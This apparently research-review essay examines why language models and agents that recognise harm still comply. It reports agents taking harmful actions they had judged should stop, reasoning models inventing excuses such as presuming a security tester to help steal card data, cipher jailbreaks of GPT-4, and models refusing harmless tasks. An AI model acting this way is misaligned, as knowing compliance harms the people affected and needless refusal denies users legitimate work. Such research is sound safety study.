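When a model works as an agent, it may send emails, make bookings or change settings, so complying with a harmful request means taking a harmful action. Two studies from 2025 found that agents were much better at identifying risky actions than at avoiding them. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, agents scored almost perfectly when they judged risky actions in abstract descriptions, but on average they passed only 13.3% of the tests in which they had to avoid such actions.

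*ManagerBench* (2025) gave models a choice between an option that served a business goal and a less harmful one. On a scale where 1 meant the option serving the goal was much more harmful and 4 was neutral, people's ratings averaged 2.14, and the models' averages ranged from 1.07 to 2.99. Many models still chose the harmful option. The averages rule out a general inability to compare harms, but they don't show whether a model chose the harmful option in the same scenarios where it rated that option as worse.

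*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' judgements with their actions on each task. The agents handled ordinary office requests on a simulated computer. In one task, a colleague asks for a spa booking for Mei Lin. According to one page, she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. According to another, the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C. Neither page is alarming by itself, and the user means no harm, so these tasks test whether a model responds to a danger, not whether it refuses a malicious user.

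Zhou and colleagues also showed the same models all the relevant pages in a separate test and asked whether to proceed or stop. They then matched each verdict with what the agent did, using server logs instead of a judge. An agent held back if it didn't confirm the dangerous item, whether it stopped, chose a safe alternative or never finished. The percentages for the harmful tasks are:

| Model | Said stop | Held back on tasks where it said stop | Held back on other tasks |
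|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no reasoning | 62 | 32 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with reasoning | 94 | 52 | 7 |
| Newer build (1017), no reasoning | 73 | 38 | 6 |
| Newer build (1017), with reasoning | 97 | 84 | 25 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, with reasoning | 90 | 60 | 16 |

(The 25% is only 3 tasks out of 12.)

The models seldom held back from an action unless they had judged it unsafe, so the link between judgement and action is much stronger than in *Safety for Whom?*. But they still took between 16% and 68% of the actions they had judged should be stopped. Knowing a model's verdicts also does little to improve predictions of what it will do. For GLM, prediction accuracy rises from 55% to 62%, and for the other four models the gain is 4 points or less. When a model's verdict is "stop" on nearly every harmful task, the verdicts give almost no indication of which tasks it will carry out.

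The models gave a "stop" verdict on 9% to 15% of the harmless versions of the same tasks with reasoning switched on, and on 38% to 44% with it off. Many of the correct verdicts they gave on harmful tasks with reasoning off may therefore reflect general caution rather than recognition of harm.

### Recognition at the moment of action

A model that recognises a danger when it sees all the pages together may not notice it while carrying out the task. Zhou and colleagues checked what the agents wrote during the tasks. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did not mention the crucial fact about the person in 99% of the runs in which it took the harmful action. With reasoning, the newer build stated the conflict before acting in 81% to 87% of such runs. In one run, an agent noted that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker and still confirmed the booking.

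They also paused some runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash just before the final click and asked whether to carry out the action. With reasoning on, the agent said stop in 45% of the harmful tasks when the fact about the person was on the current page, but in only 9% to 14% when it had read the fact earlier in an email. Some of the apparent knowing compliance in the table above is therefore a failure to carry a fact from one page to the next. When the agent recognised the danger at the point of acting, it usually held back, though it confirmed the action anyway in 14 of the 66 cases where it had said stop.

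Asking a model whether a request is harmful before it responds can change the behaviour that the evaluator wants to measure. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) examined tasks such as applying a harmless-sounding instruction to harmful text from the user. When the prompt asked for a safety check first, harmful responses became much rarer in every model, falling below 5% for several. To measure ordinary behaviour, an evaluator therefore has to ask the question in a separate conversation or look for signs of recognition in text that the model writes anyway.

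*AURA-Eval* (2026) takes the second approach. It stops 20 models at a risky point in a task and has each write its next thought and action, then checks whether the model recognises the risk in its thought and whether its action is safe. The models acted unsafely more often when there was no safe way to do what the user wanted. The most advanced models did so in 27% to 40% of those cases, compared with 5% to 7% when a safe way existed. Zhou and colleagues' test always offers a safe alternative, so it may overstate how safely agents would act if their only safe choice was to refuse.

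The newest proprietary models in Zhou and colleagues' study rarely took the harmful action. At its low reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5.5 never took it, and in 90% of harmful runs it stopped and named the risk. It also stopped and named a risk in 16% of the harmless versions. The study makes the task-by-task comparison with a separate verdict only for the DeepSeek and GLM models, so the evidence that Claude recognised harm comes from its own messages.

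A low rate of harmful actions isn't enough to show that a model recognised a harmful request or refused it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, at its high reasoning setting, took the harmful action in 0.2% of runs, but it failed to finish the task in 95%, usually because it kept returning to the same pages. It also failed to finish 75% of the harmless versions.

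## Why do models that refuse harmful requests fail multiple-choice tests?

A model that refuses harmful requests may fail multiple-choice questions about them because it learned how refusals are worded without learning what makes a request harmful. Or it may be able to identify the safe answer but have trouble with the format, for instance because it tends to pick whichever option comes first. The experiments from 2023 and 2024 support the second explanation more strongly, especially for small open models. They don't rule out the first, though, and both problems can contribute to the same wrong answer.

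### A memorised style of refusal

Wang and colleagues favour the first explanation, which they call mismatched generalisation, an idea from Alexander Wei and colleagues' work on jailbreaks. Pre-training gives a model abilities that work across a wide range of tasks and formats, but safety training covers only part of that range. Outside that part, the model can still use its abilities but may not behave safely. For example, other researchers got unsafe output from GPT-4 by writing to it in cipher, which it could read but its safety training had apparently not covered.

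On this account, multiple-choice questions are another format that safety training didn't cover. Most safety training pairs an ordinary request with a safe reply, so a model can do well by memorising the style of such replies. That style doesn't help it choose between a safe and an unsafe answer shown side by side.

The argument combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. A model could understand harm well from pre-training, since that text contains plenty of information about what is illegal or dangerous, and its safety training might still fail to carry over to multiple choice. Such a model could identify the harmful answer but wouldn't have learned to prefer the other one.

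To show that the format itself wasn't to blame, Wang and colleagues compared the models' scores on the ARC science questions with and without the answer options. GPT-4, with access to web search, marked the open-ended answers. The average scores, in percent, were:

| Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 76.2 | 81.5 | 5.3 |
| Safety | 50.9 | 94.7 | 43.8 |

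If models were simply bad at multiple choice, they should also do much worse on science questions when given options. ChatGLM2-6B, a small Chinese model, is the clearest counterexample. It did slightly better on science questions with options (71%) than without (66%), yet it passed only 17% of the multiple-choice safety questions.

The average gap in science is small, but it varies widely between models. InternLM-7B scored 18 points higher with options than without, while Vicuna-7B and both Baichuan2 models scored 17 to 24 points lower (24 for Vicuna-7B). Those three models also did badly on the multiple-choice safety questions, and their results on the science control suggest that they have some trouble with the format.

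### Problems with the science control

The two multiple-choice tests probably had different passing rules. Wang and colleagues say that a model had to choose correctly in every option order to pass a safety question, but they don't mention this rule for the science questions in the main text or the appendix. If they asked each science question only once, the science scores are higher than they would have been under the stricter rule.

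The rule makes a big difference for a model that guesses or favours one position. This table assumes that the safe answer comes first half the time when the evaluator uses only one order:

| How the model answers a two-option question | Passes with one order (%) | Passes with both orders (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the safe answer | 100 | 100 |
| Guesses at random | 50 | 25 |
| Always picks the first option | 50 | 0 |
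| Recognises the safe answer to 20% of questions and otherwise picks the first option | 60 | 20 |
| Always picks the harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

MOSS passed 8 of the 75 safety questions. A model that guessed would pass about 19 on average, and would pass 8 or fewer less than 1% of the time, so MOSS was probably not guessing. It most likely kept choosing the same position after the answers had switched places, though it may instead have tended to choose the harmful answers or often failed to give a usable reply. ChatGLM2-6B passed 13 questions and Baichuan2-7B passed 15. Those scores are also below the average for guessing, but could be due to chance.

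Wang and colleagues don't report the results for each order, but their average pass rate of 50.9% means that the models' average accuracy in a single order was between 50.9% and 75.4%. It would be 50.9% if the models got every failed question wrong in both orders, and 75.4% (50.9% plus half of the remaining 49.1%) if they got every failed question wrong in only one. Even 75.4% would be a worse result than the similar 76.2% for science, because a guess is right half the time with two options and only a quarter of the time with the usual four in ARC. The passing rule could therefore explain much of the gap between the two multiple-choice scores, but probably not all of it.

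Newer data show what a strict rule might have done to the science scores. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, asked four models the ARC-Challenge questions once for every rotation of the options. Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 77%, close to the average of Wang and colleagues' models, but its answer to 30% of the questions changed with the rotation. If it had needed the right answer in every rotation, it would have scored at most 70%, and possibly as little as 47%. GPT-4.1 mini, with an accuracy of 96%, changed its answer on only 6% of the questions and would have scored at least 90%. (Four rotations are a harder test than two orders, so the cost to Wang and colleagues' models would probably have been smaller.)

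The open-ended tests also differ, because a confused reply usually passes as a safe answer but fails as a science answer. This would produce a larger gap between open-ended and multiple-choice scores for safety than for science, even if a model understood both subjects equally well.

The multiple-choice instructions may also have misled some models, because they asked which answer was "better" without mentioning safety. In a science question, "better" clearly means correct, but in a safety question it could mean more helpful.

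A fair control would use science questions with two options and the same passing rule as the safety questions, and the safety questions would ask for the safer answer. Without that control, the comparison shows that the models had some skill at multiple choice, but it doesn't show that the format had little effect on their safety scores.

### Position bias can be a sign of uncertainty

A model may choose an answer by its position because it can't decide between the options. If so, position bias and a weak grasp of harm are parts of the same explanation.

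Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 versions of open models on 12 benchmarks. They asked each question with the answer options in every rotation and counted how often the chosen answer changed. A model that always picks A counts as changing its answer, because A contains a different answer each time. More accurate models changed their answers less often (a rank correlation of −0.95).

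Within a model, the answers that changed were mostly ones it gave with low confidence. Ok and colleagues measured the gap in probability between the model's two leading options. In a typical model, about 85% of the time, a question whose answer changed had a smaller gap than one whose answer stayed the same. This doesn't prove that uncertainty caused the changes, but it means we can't conclude from MOSS's low score that a position bias hid an ability to recognise the safe answers. The bias may have determined MOSS's answers because it could barely distinguish the safe options from the unsafe ones.

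Comparing the same model across two formats can show whether the format causes the failures, and the two direct tests by Mou and colleagues make this possible. Llama-2-7B failed 56% of the multiple-choice questions but only 27% of the labeling questions. A model with no grasp of harm should have failed about half of each. A good part of Llama-2-7B's trouble therefore came from having to choose between answers.

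ChatGLM3-6B did much better at choosing between two responses than at labelling single ones. It could evidently distinguish the two when it was given both, perhaps because one was a refusal. A single direct test would not be a fair measure of either model's knowledge of harm.

### Training on safe answers alone

To test their explanation further, Wang and colleagues trained ChatGLM2 and MOSS on the open-ended safety questions from their own test, with the safe option as the model answer. Both models then answered all 75 open-ended questions safely. These are their scores before and after, in percent:

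| Model | Open-ended before | Open-ended after | Multiple choice before | Multiple choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2 | 85.33 | 100 | 17.33 | 29.33 |
| MOSS | 94.67 | 100 | 10.67 | 6.67 |

One of the two options in the multiple-choice test was the answer the model had just trained on, yet both models usually failed to choose it consistently. This is good evidence that a model can learn to give safe answers without getting much better at choosing them. A developer who tested such a model only with open-ended questions would greatly overestimate how well it would moderate content.

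But the result doesn't show why the skill failed to transfer. If MOSS usually picked the option in the same position, training on open-ended answers would not have changed its multiple-choice score much. A science version of the experiment would have been informative, with the models learning the correct open-ended answers and then taking the multiple-choice test. If they still chose badly, the problem would be the format rather than their grasp of safety.

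The changes are also small in absolute terms. ChatGLM2 passed 9 more questions than before, and MOSS passed 3 fewer, a drop that could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues got much larger gains by training models on multiple-choice questions, but this training could have taught the models the format, the meaning of "safe", or both.

### Refusing to choose and choosing wrongly

Some models fail because they refuse to answer the question. Li and colleagues blamed the low multiple-choice scores in their own tests partly on overly strict refusals and partly on models that didn't follow instructions well. Mou and colleagues measured how much such problems mattered by sorting the failures of five models into two classes. In one, the model made no choice, typically because it said that it couldn't help. In the other, it chose the harmful response. The figures are percentages of all questions:

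| Model | Total failures | No usable choice | Chose the harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20.53 | 0.20 | 20.33 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.39 | 0.76 | 14.63 |
| Llama-2-7B | 56.24 | 3.60 | 52.64 |
| Llama-2-13B | 31.62 | 13.87 | 17.75 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 46.60 | 0.48 | 46.12 |

Refusing to choose an answer accounts for 44% of Llama-2-13B's failures but no more than about 6% of any other model's. GPT-3.5 classified the failures, and Mou and colleagues don't report a human check of its classifications.

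In the published example of a reply with no usable choice, the request is for help manipulating someone, and the safe option is a polite refusal that offers to help with respectful communication. The model repeats nearly all of that refusal but doesn't name an option, so the scoring program counts the reply as a failure, although the model has in effect given the safe answer. If many of Llama-2-13B's replies were like this, its score reflects whether it followed the required format more than whether it recognised harm.

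The failures in the last column are harder to interpret. A model might choose the harmful response because it doesn't recognise the harm, because it favours the position where that response appears, or because it thinks the response is more helpful. Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B chose the harmful response about half the time, as they would if they guessed, or if they always picked the same position and the safe response appeared equally often in each. Mou and colleagues don't report results by position, so we can't tell which happened. ChatGPT and Mistral-7B chose the harmful response far less than half the time, so they must have used the content to some extent.

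### Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning

Small changes to a prompt, such as adding a few examples of how to answer, can also help to separate the explanations. The examples might help a great deal if a model knows what is harmful but misunderstands the task, but they shouldn't help much if it lacks that knowledge.

When Mou and colleagues added three handwritten examples to each question, Llama-3-8B's failure rate fell from 66.08% to 23.44% on choosing the better response and from 42.96% to 15.57% on safety judgements. Three examples can hardly give a model the ability to recognise harm in 1,442 varied requests, so Llama-3-8B must already have had much of that ability. The examples probably demonstrated how to reply and that a refusal could be the right choice.

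Wang and colleagues saw something similar in ChatGLM2. With three examples in the prompt, it passed 46.67% of the multiple-choice safety questions, compared with 17.33% without them. Training it on the safe answers to every question in the test had raised its score only to 29.33%. MOSS didn't benefit from the examples and passed 6.67%. A lack of understanding remains most plausible for MOSS, though it also did worst on the science questions.

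Mou and colleagues tested a second change, in which the model explained its reasoning before answering. These are the average failure rates of their 13 models, in percent:

| Version of the question | Choosing the better response | Safety judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 26.5 | 28.6 |
| With three examples | 21.5 | 16.9 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 30.3 | 36.4 |

Although the averages improved, examples helped 8 of the 13 models choose the better response and made the other 5 worse, some by a large margin. GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate rose from 6.45% to 24.69%, which is hard to explain if examples only clarify the task.

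When prompted to reason before answering, 11 models failed more often on multiple-choice questions and 12 failed more often on safety judgements. Mou and colleagues suggest that a model may write out harmful material while it reasons, which then influences its answer. Alternatively, models may refuse more often when asked to discuss a harmful answer at length, and refusals count as failures. Llama-2-13B, the model most prone to such refusals, saw its failure rate on multiple-choice questions rise from 31.62% to 47.09%. Mou and colleagues didn't sort the failures from this version of the test, so either explanation could be right.

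Wang and colleagues got the opposite result. Their step-by-step prompt raised the average pass rate from 50.9% to 57.9%, and 10 of the 14 models improved. Baichuan2-7B went from 20% to 46.67%. But this prompt first asked whether each option was safe and then which was "safer", while the original asked only which was "better", so the clearer question may have helped as much as the reasoning. Either way, Baichuan2-7B could recognise many more safe answers than it picked with the original prompt.

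A test without multiple choice also suggests that these models had some grasp of harm. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 were among the models that rarely gave harmful responses after a safety check. For every model tested, the check's verdict matched the model's subsequent behaviour in more than 93.5% of cases. The model families that did badly on multiple-choice tests could therefore often flag harmful text when prompted to. Figures for harmless text would strengthen this evidence, since a model that flagged everything would also have given few harmful responses.

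### Looking inside the models

Mou and colleagues also looked for causes in the models' internal calculations. They first estimated how much each word in a prompt mattered to Llama-2-7B. In a plain request for a tutorial on making a bomb, the most important words were "write" and "tutorial". When the request was part of a jailbreak or a multiple-choice question, more of the importance fell on the surrounding text. They conclude that the model's safety training fails on these prompts because the extra text draws its attention away from the harmful request.

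This would support the format explanation, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a few examples in one model. To answer a multiple-choice question correctly, a model has to attend to the instructions and two long answers, so some shift toward them would occur even when the model got the question right. The scores are rescaled within each prompt, so a word's weight in one prompt is hard to compare with its weight in another. And even in the plain request, which models nearly always handled safely, the most important words weren't the harmful ones.

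Their second analysis points towards a weak grasp of harm. A model represents a text internally as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Mou and colleagues took the points for harmful and harmless responses and measured how far apart the centres of the two groups were, and how widely the points in each group were spread around their own centre. Dividing the spread by the distance between the centres gives a ratio that is lower when the groups are easier to tell apart:

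| Model | Ratio | Average failure rate on the two direct tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 1.67 | 41.72 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.63 | 41.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.45 | 27.91 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1.29 | 15.50 |

The models that separated the groups better also failed less often. With four models, the two columns would agree this closely by chance about 4% of the time. However, they agree only because the failure rate is an average across tasks. Of the four models, Mistral-7B failed most often on safety judgements but least often on choosing the better response.

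The ratio may not measure a grasp of harm, either. The harmless responses were mostly refusals, and the harmful ones mostly began by agreeing to help. A model could place the two groups far apart because their styles differ, without representing either as harmful. This would be the memorised style Wang and colleagues describe, but here more of it goes with better rather than worse results on multiple-choice tests.

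### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models follow formats much better. When Gringras tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the scoring program extracted an answer from all but 10 of 2,200 multiple-choice replies. The models still scored lower with answer options than without them on the tests of bias, sycophancy and truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, they scored 79.3% with options and 85.0% without.

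As a control, Gringras also asked the models 50 general knowledge questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic subjects. All five did better with options, scoring 85.4% overall compared with 76.2% without them. So these models have no general difficulty with multiple choice. However, as in Wang and colleagues' control, an open-ended knowledge answer had to be correct, while an open-ended answer about bias only had to be unbiased. A few of the knowledge questions also made little sense without their options.

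Gringras suggests that answer options may lower sycophancy scores because they show the model an answer that agrees with the user, which it would have to come up with itself in an open-ended test. The same could happen with harmful requests, since a multiple-choice question presents a harmful answer that the model might never have written. The format would have this effect even on a model that followed every instruction perfectly.

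Option order still affects answers too, particularly when questions are hard. In Hanna and Feng's tests, rotating the options changed Claude Haiku 4.5's answer on 8% of the ARC questions and 23% of the MMLU questions, and Llama-3.1-8B's answer on 55% of the MMLU questions. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that changing the order of options, or the position of the correct one, moved scores on a set of graduate-level science questions by more than five percentage points in most cases. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, neither step-by-step prompting nor telling a model that the options are in random order removes the bias from option order.

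Questions with several correct answers, like the five-option ones in *LinguaSafe*, may have the same weakness. When *SATA-BENCH* (2025) shuffled the options in "select all that apply" questions, most of its measures of bias rose.

Safety-trained models can be sensitive to the order of answer options even when their average scores look stable. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a safety-trained model that switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of social bias questions when only the position of the options changed. The switches nearly cancelled out, so using one fixed order changed the overall abstention rate by just 0.21 percentage points. Evaluators can ignore this effect if they only want the average, but they need to account for it when comparing recognition and refusal on each request.

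*When Choices Become Risks* (2026) reports that some models that refuse a harmful request in open-ended form will pick a harmful option when a multiple-choice question offers no safe one. This doesn't show that they would fail to recognise a safe answer if one were offered. None of the newer studies has current models choose between a refusal and a harmful answer with the options shown in both orders, so it is unclear how much of the gap that Wang and colleagues found would appear in these models.

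## Why do models help with requests they recognise as harmful?

Models can help with requests they recognise as harmful because recognising harm and refusing depend on partly separate signals inside the model, and training can change one without changing the other. The evidence for this separation is fairly good, though it comes from open models, mostly small ones. It is harder to explain why a model refuses one harm it recognises and helps with another. The model may treat some harms as too small to justify a refusal, or its reasoning may produce an excuse for helping. The evidence for both explanations is mixed.

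### Finding a signal for harm inside a model

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers by which it represents each token, for instance to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Many probes rely on a direction, which researchers find by averaging the activations for harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones:

v = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

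For a new request with activations h, the strength of the signal is how far h lies along v, or (h · v) / |v|. Researchers can also change the signal by adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs, which they call steering. A probe shows only that the activations contain the information, so researchers can use steering to test whether it affects what the model does.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that a direction could separate harmful from harmless requests in 12 models. Some had only been pre-trained, and others had been edited to stop them refusing. A model can therefore contain information about harm whether or not it refuses.

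The information that probes detect may be cruder than the word "harm" suggests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes did poorly on requests unlike those in their training data, and that classifiers based on short sequences of words did about as well. They concluded that the probes had learned to recognise alarming words and typical phrasings of instructions. A newer detector, from *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, tracks how the signal changes from one stage of the model's calculation to the next, and averaged an F1 of 0.89 on eight benchmarks. But a detector that relied on alarming words could also score well if those words were more common in the benchmarks' harmful requests than in the harmless ones.

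### Harm and refusal at different points in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, measured activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt. The second comes slightly later because chat programs add a few formatting tokens to mark the end of the user's turn. Models refused much less often without these formatting tokens, which suggested that the decision to refuse forms at those tokens.

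The team located two groups of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which group the model's mistakes were closer to:

| Mistake | Closer group at the end of the request | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a harmful request | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |
| Refusing a harmless request | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |

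At the end of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, but a few tokens later they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. The directions for harmfulness and refusal were also nearly unrelated. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was about 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles.

Steering along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions did different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore told the model what a user wanted and asked it to answer "Certainly" if that could cause harm and "No" otherwise. In their example, the user wants to make a cake and the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

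They take this to mean that the refusal direction doesn't alter the model's judgement of harm. But "No" is also a typical way to refuse, and when the user wanted to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". The direction may therefore make the model say no to any question. A commenter on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the team's post about the paper, said that a model that was really refusing would decline to answer. The team replied that the effect might be shallower, with the model just producing refusal words. So the experiment is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, but it can't show that the refusal direction doesn't.

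*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested the harmfulness direction on newer models. Steering along it reversed 33% of the replies from Qwen2.5-14B. For Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23% at first but none in a stricter test that used random directions as a control, so the effect may not hold for every model.

### How much of what a model knows affects its refusals

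In the same study, Reblitz-Richardson also examined what information a refusal depends on, using pairs of matched requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help handling the employer's money honestly. Reblitz-Richardson ran the open model OLMo-3-7B on both requests in each pair, copied part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and measured how much this changed two signals, one for refusing and one for moral judgement.

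The copied part consisted of directions that distinguish morally loaded text from neutral text. These are the effects across 42 pairs, as percentages of the effect of copying everything:

| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 46 | 27 |
| 8 | 59 | 22 |
| 16 | 66 | 24 |

Copying more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three. Copying the harmfulness direction alone produced 33% of the full effect on refusal, at least as much as copying any number of moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on a narrow signal of harm and not on most of the moral information behind its judgements. This would explain how a model can condemn a plan when asked about it and still help carry it out.

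But the evidence has gaps. About 76% of the effect on refusal came from outside the 16 moral directions. The harmfulness direction accounts for only part of that 76%, and much of what triggers a refusal is still unidentified. With only 42 pairs, the confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal includes zero. In one test, OLMo refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests, so the results describe an internal refusal signal in a model that rarely refuses.

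Other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral directions produced 85% of the full effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, so its refusals seem to draw on moral information broadly. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, but there were too few pairs to classify it. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the study reports a correlation between the harm and refusal signals but no copying test.

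A narrow refusal signal therefore can't fully explain why models comply with requests they recognise as harmful. Llama 3.3, a larger relative of the Llama model in this study, still gave guidance for 52% of Bugaud's surveillance requests.

### Recognition and refusal come from different training

Models answer questions about harm mainly with knowledge from pre-training, while developers train them to refuse afterwards. In OLMo, the moral directions had almost reached their final pre-training form long before any safety training. At that stage, the refusal direction had only a faint precursor, and the cosine between the precursor and the refusal direction was 0.155.

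If recognition and refusal have different origins, later training could weaken refusal and leave recognition intact. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found this in open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers had trained these models from ordinary chat models on subjects such as maths and code, without any harmful material. The original chat models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests. The reasoning models gave harmful answers to 60% to 95% of them, yet labelled 95% to 99% of the same requests unsafe when asked.

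The labels are limited evidence that the models recognised harm, because a model that called every prompt unsafe would have scored 100%. The threshold for counting an answer as harmful was also low, at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Even so, the answers changed a lot while the labels showed little loss of recognition, which is hard to explain if recognising harm is enough to make a model refuse. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal signal of harm.

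Where a model encounters the information can matter too. In their tests of office agents, Zhou and colleagues put the same one-sentence warning in different places. For the spa booking, it stated both the pregnant guest's temperature limit and the temperature of the tub. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took the harmful action in these percentages of runs:

| Where the warning appeared | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
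|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 78.0 | 51.9 |
| In the colleague's email, on screen | 58.3 | 16.4 |
| In the user's instruction, quoting the colleague | 14.4 | 1.9 |
| In the user's instruction, in the user's own words | 7.6 | 2.2 |

The warning worked far better in the user's instruction than on screen, and it made little difference whose words it was in. Safety training may have mainly taught models to react to what users type, but a control experiment suggests that these agents make poor use of facts on screen whether or not anyone could get hurt. Zhou and colleagues replaced some of the safety limits with ordinary ones, such as a maximum price for a tour. When the limit appeared only on screen, the model broke it in every run with reasoning off and in 93% with reasoning on. Some of the agents' apparent knowing compliance may therefore have little to do with safety training.

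### When the harm seems too small to refuse

Many ordinary requests, such as one for help sharpening a knife, could lead to some harm, and a model that refused them all would be useless. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces guidance from Anthropic that tells Claude to weigh costs against benefits. The costs depend on how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether Claude would cause it directly. A model that follows such guidance should sometimes help with a request even though it recognises a possible harm. If an evaluator asks "Could this cause harm?" and counts every "yes" followed by help as a failure, the count will include some responses that the developer intended.

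Training may also create a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a program that scores answers so that high-scoring ones become more likely. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models trained for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both. Training for helpfulness favoured cooperative answers, and combining the two goals created a conflict inside the reward model. This makes it plausible that helpfulness sometimes outweighs harmlessness, but it doesn't show that this happens mainly when the harm is moderate.

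Bugaud's results give some support to that idea. The models complied least in the four areas where US law has dedicated criminal statutes and enforcement agencies. They complied more with labour abuse, which the law partly covers, and most with scientific fraud and surveillance, which Bugaud lists as having no such statutes. Within labour abuse, they gave guidance in 0% of answers about exploiting migrants and 84% about monitoring workers.

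But the prompts also differed in wording. The surveillance and fraud prompts tended to describe engineering tasks, while prompts in the low-compliance areas named the crime in plain legal terms. Bugaud also suggests that some topics may be more common in training data. A better test would keep the wording constant, vary only the severity, and ask each model to rate the harm's severity.

Moderate harm is also a poor explanation for what some of the office agents did, because an MRI scan is a serious risk for a patient with a pacemaker.

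A model might instead help because it is too eager to please. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* tested this on three Qwen3.5 models. The researchers trained each model on sycophantic answers while adding a sycophancy direction to its activations, then removed the direction. This left the models less sycophantic than the same training without the added direction. In the largest model, sycophantic answers fell from 345 to 131 out of 400, but refusals of harmful requests rose only from 237 to 242 out of 296. In the smallest, sycophancy fell by 43 percentage points and refusals fell by 7.

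Sycophancy mattered more when the user applied pressure, for example by expressing trust or disappointment. Ordinary training on sycophantic answers reduced the largest model's refusals of these requests from 272 to 190, but a version trained with the direction applied more strongly refused 268.

The study's judge classed harmful answers that explicitly acknowledged the harm separately from those that did not, but the study reports no figures for the two classes, so it does not show how often models help after acknowledging harm. It also does not separately measure whether the models recognised the harm, and it treats the idea that they knowingly help in order to please as an untested hypothesis.

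### Reasoning past the harm

Yong and Bach also examined what reasoning models wrote before they answered. When a user asked for a strategy to steal card details from a shop's customers, one model noted the problem but helped after supposing that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested this. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful reasoning, calls this step intent rationalisation.

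GPT-5 found at least one such excuse before 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, the model had correctly identified the request as harmful in its reasoning. This is the clearest evidence that models knowingly comply with harmful requests in ordinary conversation, but it leaves a large share of the harmful answers unexplained.

To test the excuses' effect, Yong and Bach stopped the model s1.1-7B at an excuse and regenerated the sentence until it no longer contained one. Across the 102 cases they compared, an internal signal for complying rose by 3.1 after an excuse and a signal for perceived harm fell by 2.9, while the replacement sentences barely changed either signal. Steering the harm signal back up after the excuse restored many refusals. A model may therefore recognise the harm when it starts to reason but represent it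 less strongly by the time it answers.

Other evidence suggests that some excuses come after the decision. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that the reasoning affects whether a model refuses. But in models that had learned to reason by imitating another model, small differences in the opening sentence could settle the outcome, and a later excuse would then only justify a decision already made. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied models after training that rewarded harmful answers. Models that had earlier been trained in a set of rules argued that the rules didn't apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for a model without that earlier training. The models with and without it ended up helping about equally often, so a model evidently doesn't need an excuse to comply.

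Reasoning can also prevent harm. In the office tests, it reduced harmful actions in all four models that Zhou and colleagues ran both with and without it, including a drop from 92% to 47% for Qwen3.8-Max. Reasoning may help most when the model has to discover the danger. The office tasks required it to connect facts from different pages, which is hard without reasoning, whereas the harm in Yong and Bach's requests was obvious from the start.

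### Whether different measures detect the same recognition

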